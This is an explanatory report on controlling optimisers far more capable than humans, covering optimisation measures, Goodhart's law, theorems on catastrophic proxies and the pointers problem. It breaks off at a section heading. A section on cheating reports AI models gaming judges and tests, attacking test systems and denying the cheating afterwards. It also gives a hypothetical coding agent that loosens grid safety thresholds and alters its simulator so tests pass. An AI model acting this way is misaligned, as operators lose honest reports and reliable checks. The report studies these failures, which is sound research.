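# Pointing, limiting and steering optimisers far more capable than humans

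## What it means to point, limit or steer an optimiser

An optimiser is a system that makes outcomes ranking high by some standard much more likely than they would otherwise be. A chess program is an optimiser because, whatever the opponent plays, the game tends to end in the program's favour. Natural selection and a firm pursuing profit are optimisers too. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, like the word because it describes a system's effect on outcomes without implying that the system is conscious or has a particular inner mechanism.

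A chess player can switch off an engine they cannot beat, and the engine can act only on the board. An optimiser far more capable than people at acting in the world would have neither safeguard by default, so its makers would have to provide three kinds of control. Pointing means setting the standard the optimiser pursues. Limiting means bounding how hard, how widely or by what means it pursues that standard. Steering means keeping the ability to change the standard, or stop the system, after it has started to act.

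### How much optimisation is going on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering over outcomes and some way of weighing the space of possible outcomes, which in a finite case can be plain counting. Take the outcome that the system reached, find the share of all outcomes that are at least as good, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

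optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a system that reaches the second best of eight outcomes has landed in the top quarter, which counts as 2 bits of optimisation. A one-in-a-million result counts as 19.9 bits, by the arithmetic in *How to measure optimisation power*. The measure uses a logarithm because the shares soon become extremely small. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the number of times you would have to randomly reshuffle a book's letters to match a Shakespeare play.

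Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so the counting is usually replaced by a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing. Two bits then means there was a one-in-four chance of an outcome at least this good if the system did nothing. Most of the objections concern this default. As one reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* remarked, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the score depends heavily on the surroundings, and finding the right default may be most of the problem. The measure also ignores effort. If one button yields the best possible world and another yields a taco, pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation, even though both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky granted that nobody will calculate exact values for most real problems and offered the measure as an ideal to compare against.

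An ordering only ranks outcomes. A utility function also gives each outcome a number, so that a gamble can be compared with a sure thing. The standard justification is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices between gambles meet some weak consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so only ratios of differences are meaningful.

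In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimising system differently, as one that moves from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The AI safety company Conjecture later adapted this definition in *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022). For example, a program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction will reach the same answer even if someone overwrites its current guess halfway through, and a building crew will rebuild a wall that disappears overnight. The definition doesn't require a separate agent, so a growing tree qualifies. It may be too broad, since a metal bar evening out its temperature also seems to qualify.

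Flint's version adds robustness, which can be harmful as well as useful, because an attempt to switch the optimiser off is one more disturbance for it to overcome. The crew that rebuilds the missing wall will rebuild it just as reliably if the owner took it down on purpose and forgot to tell them.

### The Boltzmann optimiser

Neither account shows where a person could intervene, and a formula that separates the parts of an optimiser helps with this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as anything that takes a power k (zero or more), a target function g and a starting distribution p over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. Raising k never lowers the expected value of g. As k grows without bound, the probability concentrates where g is near its maximum, and the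 expected value of g approaches that maximum.

Many procedures qualify, including a crude one that jumps straight to a single best state as soon as k exceeds zero. The Boltzmann optimiser is a smoother example for a finite set of states:

probability of state x = p(x)·e^(k·g(x)) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y)·e^(k·g(y)) over all states y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the probability each state would have had anyway by a factor that grows exponentially with the state's score.

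Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, uses the standard example of asking an AI to paint one car pink. The fear is that the AI will fill the galaxies with pink cars instead of painting the one car and stopping. To apply the formula, suppose there are just four possible outcomes and that g was carelessly chosen to increase with the number of pink cars. The starting figures below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the formula.

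| Outcome | Starting probability p | Score g | At k = 1 | At k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pink car | 90% | 0 | 73.1% | under 0.01% |
| One pink car | 9% | 1 | 19.9% | under 0.01% |
| Every car in town pink | 0.9% | 2 | 5.4% | 0.04% |
| Pink cars from all reachable matter | 0.1% | 3 | 1.6% | 99.96% |

The one-in-a-thousand starting chance of the last outcome is far too high. If it were a thousand times smaller, the same result would still occur, but at a k about seven higher.

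Pointing an optimiser means choosing g. If g assigns a score of 1 to one pink car and 0 to everything else, and k stays at 10, the probability of one pink car rises to 99.95 per cent.

Limiting an optimiser leaves g unchanged and restricts either k or the states the optimiser can reach. Capping k works poorly in this example. No value of k raises the chance of one pink car above 28 per cent, and near the best value the all-matter outcome already has a chance of about 12 per cent. At k = 1 the danger is small, but usually nothing gets done. The other way is to make some states unreachable. A machine with a single tin of paint cannot bring about the last two outcomes, and without them even the careless g at k = 10 gives one pink car 99.95 per cent of the time.

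Steering, which the formula has no term for, concerns whether someone can still replace g with another function, or set k to zero, before the outcome is settled.

The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, and doubling every value of g has exactly the same effect as doubling k, so a rule such as "keep k below 2" has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale of g. The amount of optimisation also depends on whose ordering of outcomes one uses. The all-matter outcome represents about ten bits under the table's ordering, because only a thousandth of the starting probability is on outcomes ranked at least that high, but it represents zero bits under the ordering of an owner who thinks it the worst of the four.

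### World models and proxies

Real systems need a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that is used for prediction and planning, rather than a list of four outcomes. *Steering systems*, an essay on how ordinary parts might combine into a dangerous system, sketches a design with three separate components: a world modeller that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, an evaluation function that scores states, and a planner that picks which actions are worth exploring. In such a design, g can only rank what the world model represents, so "pink car" has to correspond to something in the world model before anyone can point the system at it. The essay warns that replacing the world modeller or the planner with a better one makes the whole system more powerful, even if the evaluation function is unchanged.

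A proxy is a goal that approximates the intended one and that the system pursues in its place. Conjecture gives the example of a wish to be rich, specified as a ten-digit bank balance. That description also covers states in which the account holder is dead. The number of pink cars is a similar proxy. Both are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once something optimises it. Cross and colleagues use "proxy" more broadly, for any function close enough to human values to pass the developers' test, including the correct one.

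### One control can hold while the others fail

In a better-pointed version of the car example, the system's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. Arbital points out that the system still wouldn't stop. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car beats one with a 0.999 chance, and some further measure would nearly always raise the chance a little, such as another coat of paint, a guard on the garage or a few million spare cars. The utility function matches the request just as the owner phrased it, but the lack of a limit on the system's effort still ruins the result.

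A fair reply is that this function was never right, because it leaves out the rest of the world, which the owner also cared about. A function that included everything the owner cares about would need no limit. The case for limits rests on doubt that anyone can write that function down, or get it into a machine and know that it is there.

Limiting can also succeed alone. If the system has one tin of paint and one afternoon, and mistakes the neighbour's car for the owner's, pointing has failed and the owner may be unable to stop it, but only one car needs respraying. Steering may also be the only one that works. If the system has a warehouse of paint and starts on every car in the street, the owner can notice at the second car and stop it. This depends on the owner noticing in time and on the first steps being reversible, as they are with painting. Finally, pointing and limiting may both succeed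 while steering fails. If the owner changes their mind and wants blue, a system that can't be redirected will still paint the car pink.

Conjecture describes AI risk in general in nearly the same terms. The danger comes from unbounded, atomic optimisation of a faulty proxy. Unbounded means finite but without a known limit, and atomic means that nobody can in practice interrupt it. A process can be atomic because it is too fast or because people cannot tell what it is doing. A less often noticed cause is that stopping it may require many firms or governments to agree, in which case steering fails without any resistance from the machine.

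The three controls overlap. Arbital's *Limited AGI* classes low impact, the aim of achieving a task while changing little else, as a hybrid of limitation and alignment, because a successful penalty on impact would keep the system from preferring larger plans. The penalty is part of g, so the limit is only as good as the definition of "impact" and has the same problems as pointing. Withholding paint, or not running a search at all, does not depend on g in this way. The obstacle there is that a general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its makers cannot simply build one strong and the other weak.

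### Rival vocabularies

"Alignment" is ambiguous. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* splits it into aimability, which is getting a system to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, and goalcraft, which is working out what goals would lead to the best outcomes. In informal Twitter polls by the essay's author, people were about evenly divided over which of these "alignment" means. The essay treats the two as nearly independent, like designing an engine and deciding where to drive. They seem less independent than that, since a goal is useful only if the machine can represent it, but the distinction is sound. Pointing, as used here, belongs to aimability. It covers what the goal refers to and what actually drives the system, but not whether the goal is wise. Nate Soares, in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at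 all”* (2023), holds that aimability is the larger part of the alignment problem.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "steering" more broadly than this report does. His Arbital essay *The steering problem* is about whether anyone with black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities can write a program as useful as a well-motivated human who has them. Christiano's example is an AI that runs an academic conference. Specifying exactly what makes a conference good looks hopeless. An AI that imitates successful organisers can never do better than they do. One that maximises attendees' measured satisfaction either needs a very expensive survey or designs the conference to score well on a cheap one. Christiano then divides the work on goal-directed agents into specifying goals, building agents that reliably pursue them, and designing agents that "fail gracefully", without resisting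 correction when their goals are slightly off. In this report's terms, the first two are pointing and only the third is steering. The third is close to corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

*Steering systems* uses "steering" for what an optimiser does to the world, as when a chess engine steers the game towards checkmate. This report calls that "optimisation" and uses "steering" only for what people do to an optimiser.

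### Sovereigns and tasks

The remaining distinction is between sovereign AIs and task AIs. A sovereign AI pursues long-range goals on its own, and its makers trust it to do so without human correction. A task AI does limited jobs that its users give it and then stops. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls the second kind a genie and adds a third, the oracle, which only answers questions. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* record Bostrom's view that genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, and that each of the three types could more or less emulate the others. People hope to control each type in a different way.

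A sovereign relies entirely on pointing, while a task AI also relies on limiting and steering. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives reasons for thinking a task AI easier to build. It can ask its users when a request is unclear, it needs only enough power for the job, and describing one job safely, even curing cancer, should take less than describing everything that matters. Even so, the entry estimates that these advantages only reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that whoever gives orders to an obedient machine faces continuing temptation. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022) adds that the two designs face different difficulties, so someone who switches between them can answer each objection by citing the design it does not apply to.

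People disagree about how much safety a human in the loop adds. In an exchange beneath the Arbital entry, Christiano proposes taking any genie that consults its user and building a near copy that does so only occasionally, and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the user would have said. The copy should fail catastrophically only where the original would, or where the prediction is badly wrong. Christiano argues that a very rough model of people is enough to avoid the worst errors, such as predicting that the user would give an order that leads to their own death. If so, constant consultation would add little safety and make the system far too slow to compete with its rivals.

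Yudkowsky replies that predicting people across everything they care about is much harder than learning to avoid needless side effects and to report the large ones for checking. He thinks it more likely than not that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a cautious genie. They disagree more deeply about how much harm a wrong prediction would do. Christiano expects mistakes about human wishes to be mostly harmless, the kind that people notice and regret, while Yudkowsky expects a strong optimiser to seek out a proposal that a user would approve by mistake.

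## Why strong optimisation of a nearly right goal can end badly

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a slightly wrong picture of what humans want leads to slight mistakes or to disaster. Part of that question is mathematical. A proxy that agrees with people's values in almost every situation works almost as well as the values themselves, as long as the search for high-scoring outcomes is weak. A strong optimiser finds the outcomes that the proxy scores highest, so if the proxy badly overrates even one reachable outcome, the optimiser may well choose it.

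### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they act on, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise these mechanisms.

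Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Height helps, so the tallest candidates will be better than average, but the best player is probably not the tallest. A selector can allow for this by discounting high scores.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which it correlated with the goal. A basketball team that kept selecting for height, far beyond that of any professional player, would end up with people whose joints could not withstand the running. This variant is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply and data from the ordinary range don't show where that range ends.

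Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model (a network that learns to predict how people would rate an answer) may learn to give longer answers higher scores. A language model trained against that reward model then writes longer answers that are no better.

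In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure, as when a candidate who knows that the scouts select by height wears thick insoles. With AI, the system being optimised can do the gaming itself. Gao and colleagues thought the language models of 2022 were too weak for that, and warned that their formulas for over-optimisation might fail once models became strong enough. Their experiments are now dated, but the curve they studied is still the standard picture of over-optimisation. As optimisation raises the reward model's score, an independent measure of quality first rises and then falls.

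### Why the largest errors matter most

The curve need not bend downwards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a very simple model in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Suppose an option's true value and the error in measuring it are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. An option that measures 4 points above average is then truly 2 points better than average, on average, and one that measures 8 points above is 4 points better. Half of the measured gain is error, but pushing the measure higher still improves the real result on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

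But if extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve, the highest scores come mostly from large errors. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores, so the options with higher scores there tend to be worse.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. It argues that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure how thick the tail of the error is or locate in advance the point where more optimisation starts to do harm. The paper also calls the harmful regime a plausible default, because the error can grow along every dimension that the proxy leaves free. Being unable to locate the danger point is a fair reason for caution, but the claim about the default is weaker, since it is a guess about a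 distribution that, by the paper's own account, nobody can measure.

### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the random error with a specific defect, a goal that omits something people care about. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and human utility increases with each. Resources are limited, so some combinations of attributes are infeasible. The machine's goal increases with some of the attributes and leaves out the rest.

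The paper's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise one that counts towards the score, so the state would not be final.

That is not always bad, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first is compactness, roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than whatever level of utility one has chosen. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Human utility then eventually drops below the chosen level, whichever attributes the designers included and whatever method the machine uses.

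One example is a system that ranks posts for users. It affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the goal. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard.

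As a numerical example of the curve, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. The system can first use up spare resources, which raises revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each and utility to about 19.5, close to the best possible 20. After that, raising revenue further requires reducing diversity and well-being. The goal is best met when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a utility of 14.1, lower than at the start, even though designers who checked at the peak would have thought the goal was a good one.

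One of Sven Neth's criticisms of the model, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), is that how far utility falls depends on the floor. His example has two features, happiness and beauty, and a proxy that counts only happiness. If both features start at 3, optimising the proxy lowers total utility from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it raises the total from 4 to the same 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish harmful proxies from harmless ones.

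Neth also finds the condition too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth prefers a condition on the states where true utility is highest. If those states all keep some omitted feature above its minimum, a machine optimising a proxy that drives every omitted feature to its minimum cannot reach them. This supports the weaker conclusion that the machine ends somewhere short of the best state, rather than that the outcome is arbitrarily bad.

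Neth also thinks the model covers too few kinds of proxy. Every proxy in it is a subset of the things people care about. A proxy could instead include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly, for example by giving two features equal weight when one matters far more. It could also track something people don't care about but that usually accompanies what they do care about. Neth still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, since people often leave things out because they can't measure them.

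### Goals that include everything at the wrong rates

Cross and colleagues consider the case of wrong weights. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives expected human value down to the lowest level in the model, whatever the starting distribution and optimiser. A proxy is partially catastrophic at level η if human value ends at or below η. "Catastrophic" is relative to the model, so if the worst state in the model is only mildly bad, a catastrophic proxy leads to a mildly bad outcome.

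In one of the three settings, the developers have made sure that the agent values every attribute that people value, though it may trade them off at different rates. An optimiser of such a proxy ends on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing, but it can end anywhere on it. If the possible attribute values are bounded, a partially catastrophic proxy at level η exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

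Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible, all of them dreadful, is a point on the frontier, so some proxy that values satisfaction will still choose it. The worst possible outcome is harder to reach here, because the feasible region would need an odd shape, with a point that is neither better nor worse on all counts than any other.

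### Proxies that pass a test

In the other two settings, developers test the agent's values against human values. The first setting has finitely many world states, each scored from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best) under both the agent's values and human values. The agent passes if the two scores differ on at most a given share of states, and the problem is to find how small that share must be to rule out every catastrophic proxy.

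If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a test that excludes every fully catastrophic proxy must limit disagreement with people's values to a share of states smaller than one divided by the number of states. This allows no disagreement at all, because a single error is enough if it gives the worst state a score of 1. The test can tolerate more disagreement when some states are perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then mark down every perfect state as well as promote the worst one. Otherwise, an optimiser might settle on a perfect state. If people distinguish at least three levels of value, the smallest share of disagreement that allows a fully catastrophic proxy is the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. With 1 per cent of states perfect, a test that tolerates 1 per cent disagreement excludes every such proxy, though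 milder failures can still pass.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the first result with a railway junction, where two trains approach and an agent sets two switches. People value both trains going straight at 0.9, only one train turning at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which train it is, and both turning at 0, because the trains collide. The agent assigns the same values to the first three states but wrongly values the crash at 1.

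The table applies the Boltzmann optimiser to the agent's values. The second and third columns start with all four states equally likely. The last column starts with a 1 per cent chance of a crash and divides the rest equally.

| Optimisation power k | Chance of a crash, equal start | Expected human value, equal start | Expected human value, crash rare at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
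| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Both columns of human value tend to 0 as k grows. From the equal start, human value falls straight away. When the crash is rare at first, the agent spends its early effort on choosing among the good states, and human value climbs to about 0.82 near k = 9 before it falls. At that peak, the chance of a crash is already about 6 per cent, yet an operator who judged the agent by average results would have had good reason to keep increasing its power up to that point.

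Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches there are just over a million states, and a test that allowed one disagreement in a million would already be too lax.

The remaining setting is a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test for this setting allows small differences everywhere and large differences on a small share of states. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy passes however strict the test is. They construct it by slightly trimming the highest and lowest values of the human value function, then adding a narrow spike that reaches 1 at the state people like least and a narrow dip elsewhere, so that the function still covers the full range. If the spike is narrow enough, the proxy passes any test based on sampling.

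A narrow spike is also hard for the optimiser to hit, but this gives limited protection, because making the region a thousand times less likely at the start adds only about ten bits to the optimisation needed to reach it.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make its objective safe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

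One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective is to minimise outages while keeping the code passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces the number of outages but makes a serious blackout more likely.

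One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. In the first, an agent acts at random with no knowledge of the world. A robot controlled this way falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. In the second, a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two baselines, so only a competent agent can fail this badly.

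Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the agent's objective must contain about the designer's true preferences if the expected result is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D(threshold, baseline)

D(a, b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The baseline term b is the average true value of what the capable agent with the unrelated objective achieves, plus half a standard deviation. In the simplest version of the problem, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, b can be read as the share of outcomes that are safe, and D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe one. Each outcome has some average chance, across the environments a capable agent might be in, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. Attainability is the highest of these averages.

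The formula divides by attainability because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome on the list, so it needs others to fall back on. If each is attainable one time in a million, the list needs about a million entries.

If the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline term is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million, then D(0.5, 0.01) is about 2.33 bits and the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, or the text of a short novel, which is not prohibitive. For comparison, a commenter in a discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* estimates that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, although only some of that text bears on what people want.

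Making safe outcomes rarer raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of their rarity. With a baseline term of one in a trillion, the bound is still only 19 million bits. To reach 10¹⁵ bits at the same attainability, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of two billion. By contrast, making attainability a thousand times smaller makes the bound a thousand times larger. With an attainability of one in a billion, the example needs about 290 megabytes.

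Marklund and colleagues nevertheless consider the requirement prohibitive in practice. An outcome for the coding agent is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of them. But the terabytes are needed to single out one particular history. The theorem requires only enough information to find some safe history, which is much less if most details of the logs don't affect safety.

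Safe outcomes could still be as rare as the argument requires. Almost every arrangement of the atoms in a city is rubble, and far fewer than one in 2 to the power of two billion contain living people. Whether that makes a safe objective hard to specify depends on whether the designer has to describe each arrangement separately.

### What the theorems assume about values

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. The designer therefore has to provide information about each outcome separately. But human values are related across outcomes. Someone who objects to a poisoned reservoir on Monday will object to one on Tuesday, and an agent that has understood the first objection needs no extra bits for the second.

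Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. The agent generalises perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. The same formula holds, with the attainability of a group replacing that of an outcome. Marklund and colleagues expect this to help little, because if all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all, the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the bound does not change.

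The size of the bound depends heavily on that "if". Suppose instead that a group contains ten million safe outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. At least one is then attainable 99.995 per cent of the time, and the bound in the worked example falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Real groups of similar outcomes are neither all-or-nothing nor fully independent, and the theorem alone doesn't determine where the true requirement lies between these figures. The paper leaves richer kinds of generalisation to future work.

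The theorems also assume that what people value is independent of what the environment makes attainable, although people's wishes are shaped by what their world offers. They further assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. A designer who can revise the objective later needs to put less information into it at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove separately that a sufficiently constrained agent can do some good with very little information.

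### Whether training finds the bad proxies

Even where the assumptions hold, proving that a catastrophic proxy exists doesn't show that anyone will build one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their spike not particularly natural and saying they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strict test. Their result doesn't establish how likely a catastrophic proxy is, and estimating that probability would require a distribution over the proxies that training tends to produce. Neural networks' tendency to favour simple functions doesn't give that probability either, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it.

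Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an imperfect proxy can be harmless. If a scorer gives every answer exactly ten points too many, it still ranks the answers correctly, so no amount of optimisation will do damage. Harm depends on whether the errors favour behaviour the system can reach.

A search may also be unlikely to find an exploit that is within its reach. If a model produces an exploit once in a million answers, a system that draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score has only about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of coming across it. Training that changes the model's weights can make the same exploit common, because each time the exploit is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to produce it again.

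A bad proxy does harm only if training produces a system that pursues it and the system finds the outcome that the proxy overrates. Greater capability makes the system more likely to find that outcome, almost by definition. Whether training produces such a system is an empirical question, and current systems offer some evidence on it.

### Cheating in current systems

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a loophole without doing the task. Wahi describes a production system in which a change to the prompt raised the share of a model's explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to accept, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

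The AI safety start-up Gray Swan has launched a public tracker of such behaviour, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reward-hacking test covers 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

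Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time, the lowest rate recorded. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 per cent of the time, and models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok families between 75 and 78 per cent, as IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports. In one shortcut that the Center's researchers had noticed earlier, an agent used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering for a freelance job.

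The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of text without leaving the permitted targets. Every model it examined tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 11.4 and 14.1 per cent for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs each. Some models searched online for solutions, and some attacked the systems running the test.

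These results partly answer the objection that bad proxies exist but ordinary training might not find them. Nobody put the flaws in these checks deliberately, as a mathematician might when constructing an example. Ordinary training does find such flaws, and it produces systems that look for similar ones elsewhere. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation, which is that when training rewards a model for getting through a check, the model may learn to satisfy the check and skip the work.

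The same results are also evidence against treating the problem as unavoidable. In Gray Swan's tracker, the model that cheats most does so nearly eighty times as often as the one that cheats least. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found that the rate depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on capability. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. The most capable models are among those that cheat least, which would not be so if greater capability inevitably led models to pursue worse proxies.

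A low rate of cheating does not make an agent safe. An agent that met 100 such opportunities a day and cheated on each with an independent probability of 0.8 per cent would cheat at least once on about 55 per cent of days. Developers can only train against cheating that they notice, and models' own accounts are unreliable. When AISI asked models about their conduct, they often did not acknowledge trying to cheat, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Mazeika also warns that training may inadvertently teach models to evade the monitors.

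None of this measures the chance of a catastrophe. The theorems describe an agent that pursues one fixed score across everything it can affect, with nothing to stop it. A model that looks up an answer has taken a shortcut within one task and may have no goal beyond it. Marklund and colleagues note that most recorded cases of reward hacking are benign, and that current systems usually run with frozen weights and don't explicitly optimise an objective once deployed. They consider it an open question whether these systems behave as if they were optimising one.

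Cheating could still become more harmful. CyberScoop reports that newer models might learn more effective ways to cheat even if they cheat no more often. The harm also depends on what the agent controls. A fake rendering costs a client some money. The grid agent's altered simulator is much the same kind of shortcut, but it removes the operator's only warning of a blackout.

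## Saying what in the world a goal refers to

The theorems about proxies assume a list of outcomes, as if the designer and the machine already described the world in the same terms. A real designer first has to find what represents the pink car in the machine's world model. People, too, know cars, diamonds and one another's happiness only through their own models.

### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country, while another has no genocide. The person would much prefer the second world, but the pictures look alike, so they rank the two about equally. If the AI happens to show some mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts, the person will rank that world low.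 The AI may then conclude that people object to seeing mass graves in the news, and aim for worlds where the killing goes unreported.

The person's ratings are a proxy with systematic errors. Anything that hides an atrocity from the person raises the score, so stronger optimisation favours concealment.

Wentworth traces the failure to the fact that people value latent variables, which are quantities in a world model that the model's owner infers and never directly observes. The mind infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches the eye, and it can be wrong, as when it takes a grimace for a smile. People want the things they infer to actually be a certain way, not just to appear that way. They can even care about something they will never check, such as whether a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere.

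A person values U(Z), where U is their utility function and Z stands for the latent variables in their model of the world. Other people can only learn the person's estimate of it, E[U(Z) | what they have seen], by asking or watching them. The person's choices depend on that estimate, so the choices don't reveal where it is wrong. Choices also don't reveal how much someone values things they can't affect. Suppose U is a sum with one term for each person alive. Someone deciding whether to help a neighbour only has to compare the neighbour's term in the two cases, because the rest of the sum is the same either way. They never work out the total, and an observer learns nothing about the other terms.

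People would have similar trouble ranking the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. They would have to predict each action's effects using a model of the world that may be inaccurate, and some actions may not fit into that model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Developers face the same limit when they train a system. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, a training objective cannot depend directly on variables that the developers do not observe. They can score a drone on its camera and laser readings, but the true size and shape of the objects in front of it can affect the score only through readings.

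The pointers problem is to find which variables in the environment, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's world model, and to define "correspond". Some latent variables have no real counterpart, such as the happiness of ghosts, which a person may nevertheless care about. Others clearly do. Trees, for example, follow a pattern that even an alien would notice after studying a few of them. An AI that uses the person's model inherits its mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

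### A goal stated in outdated physics

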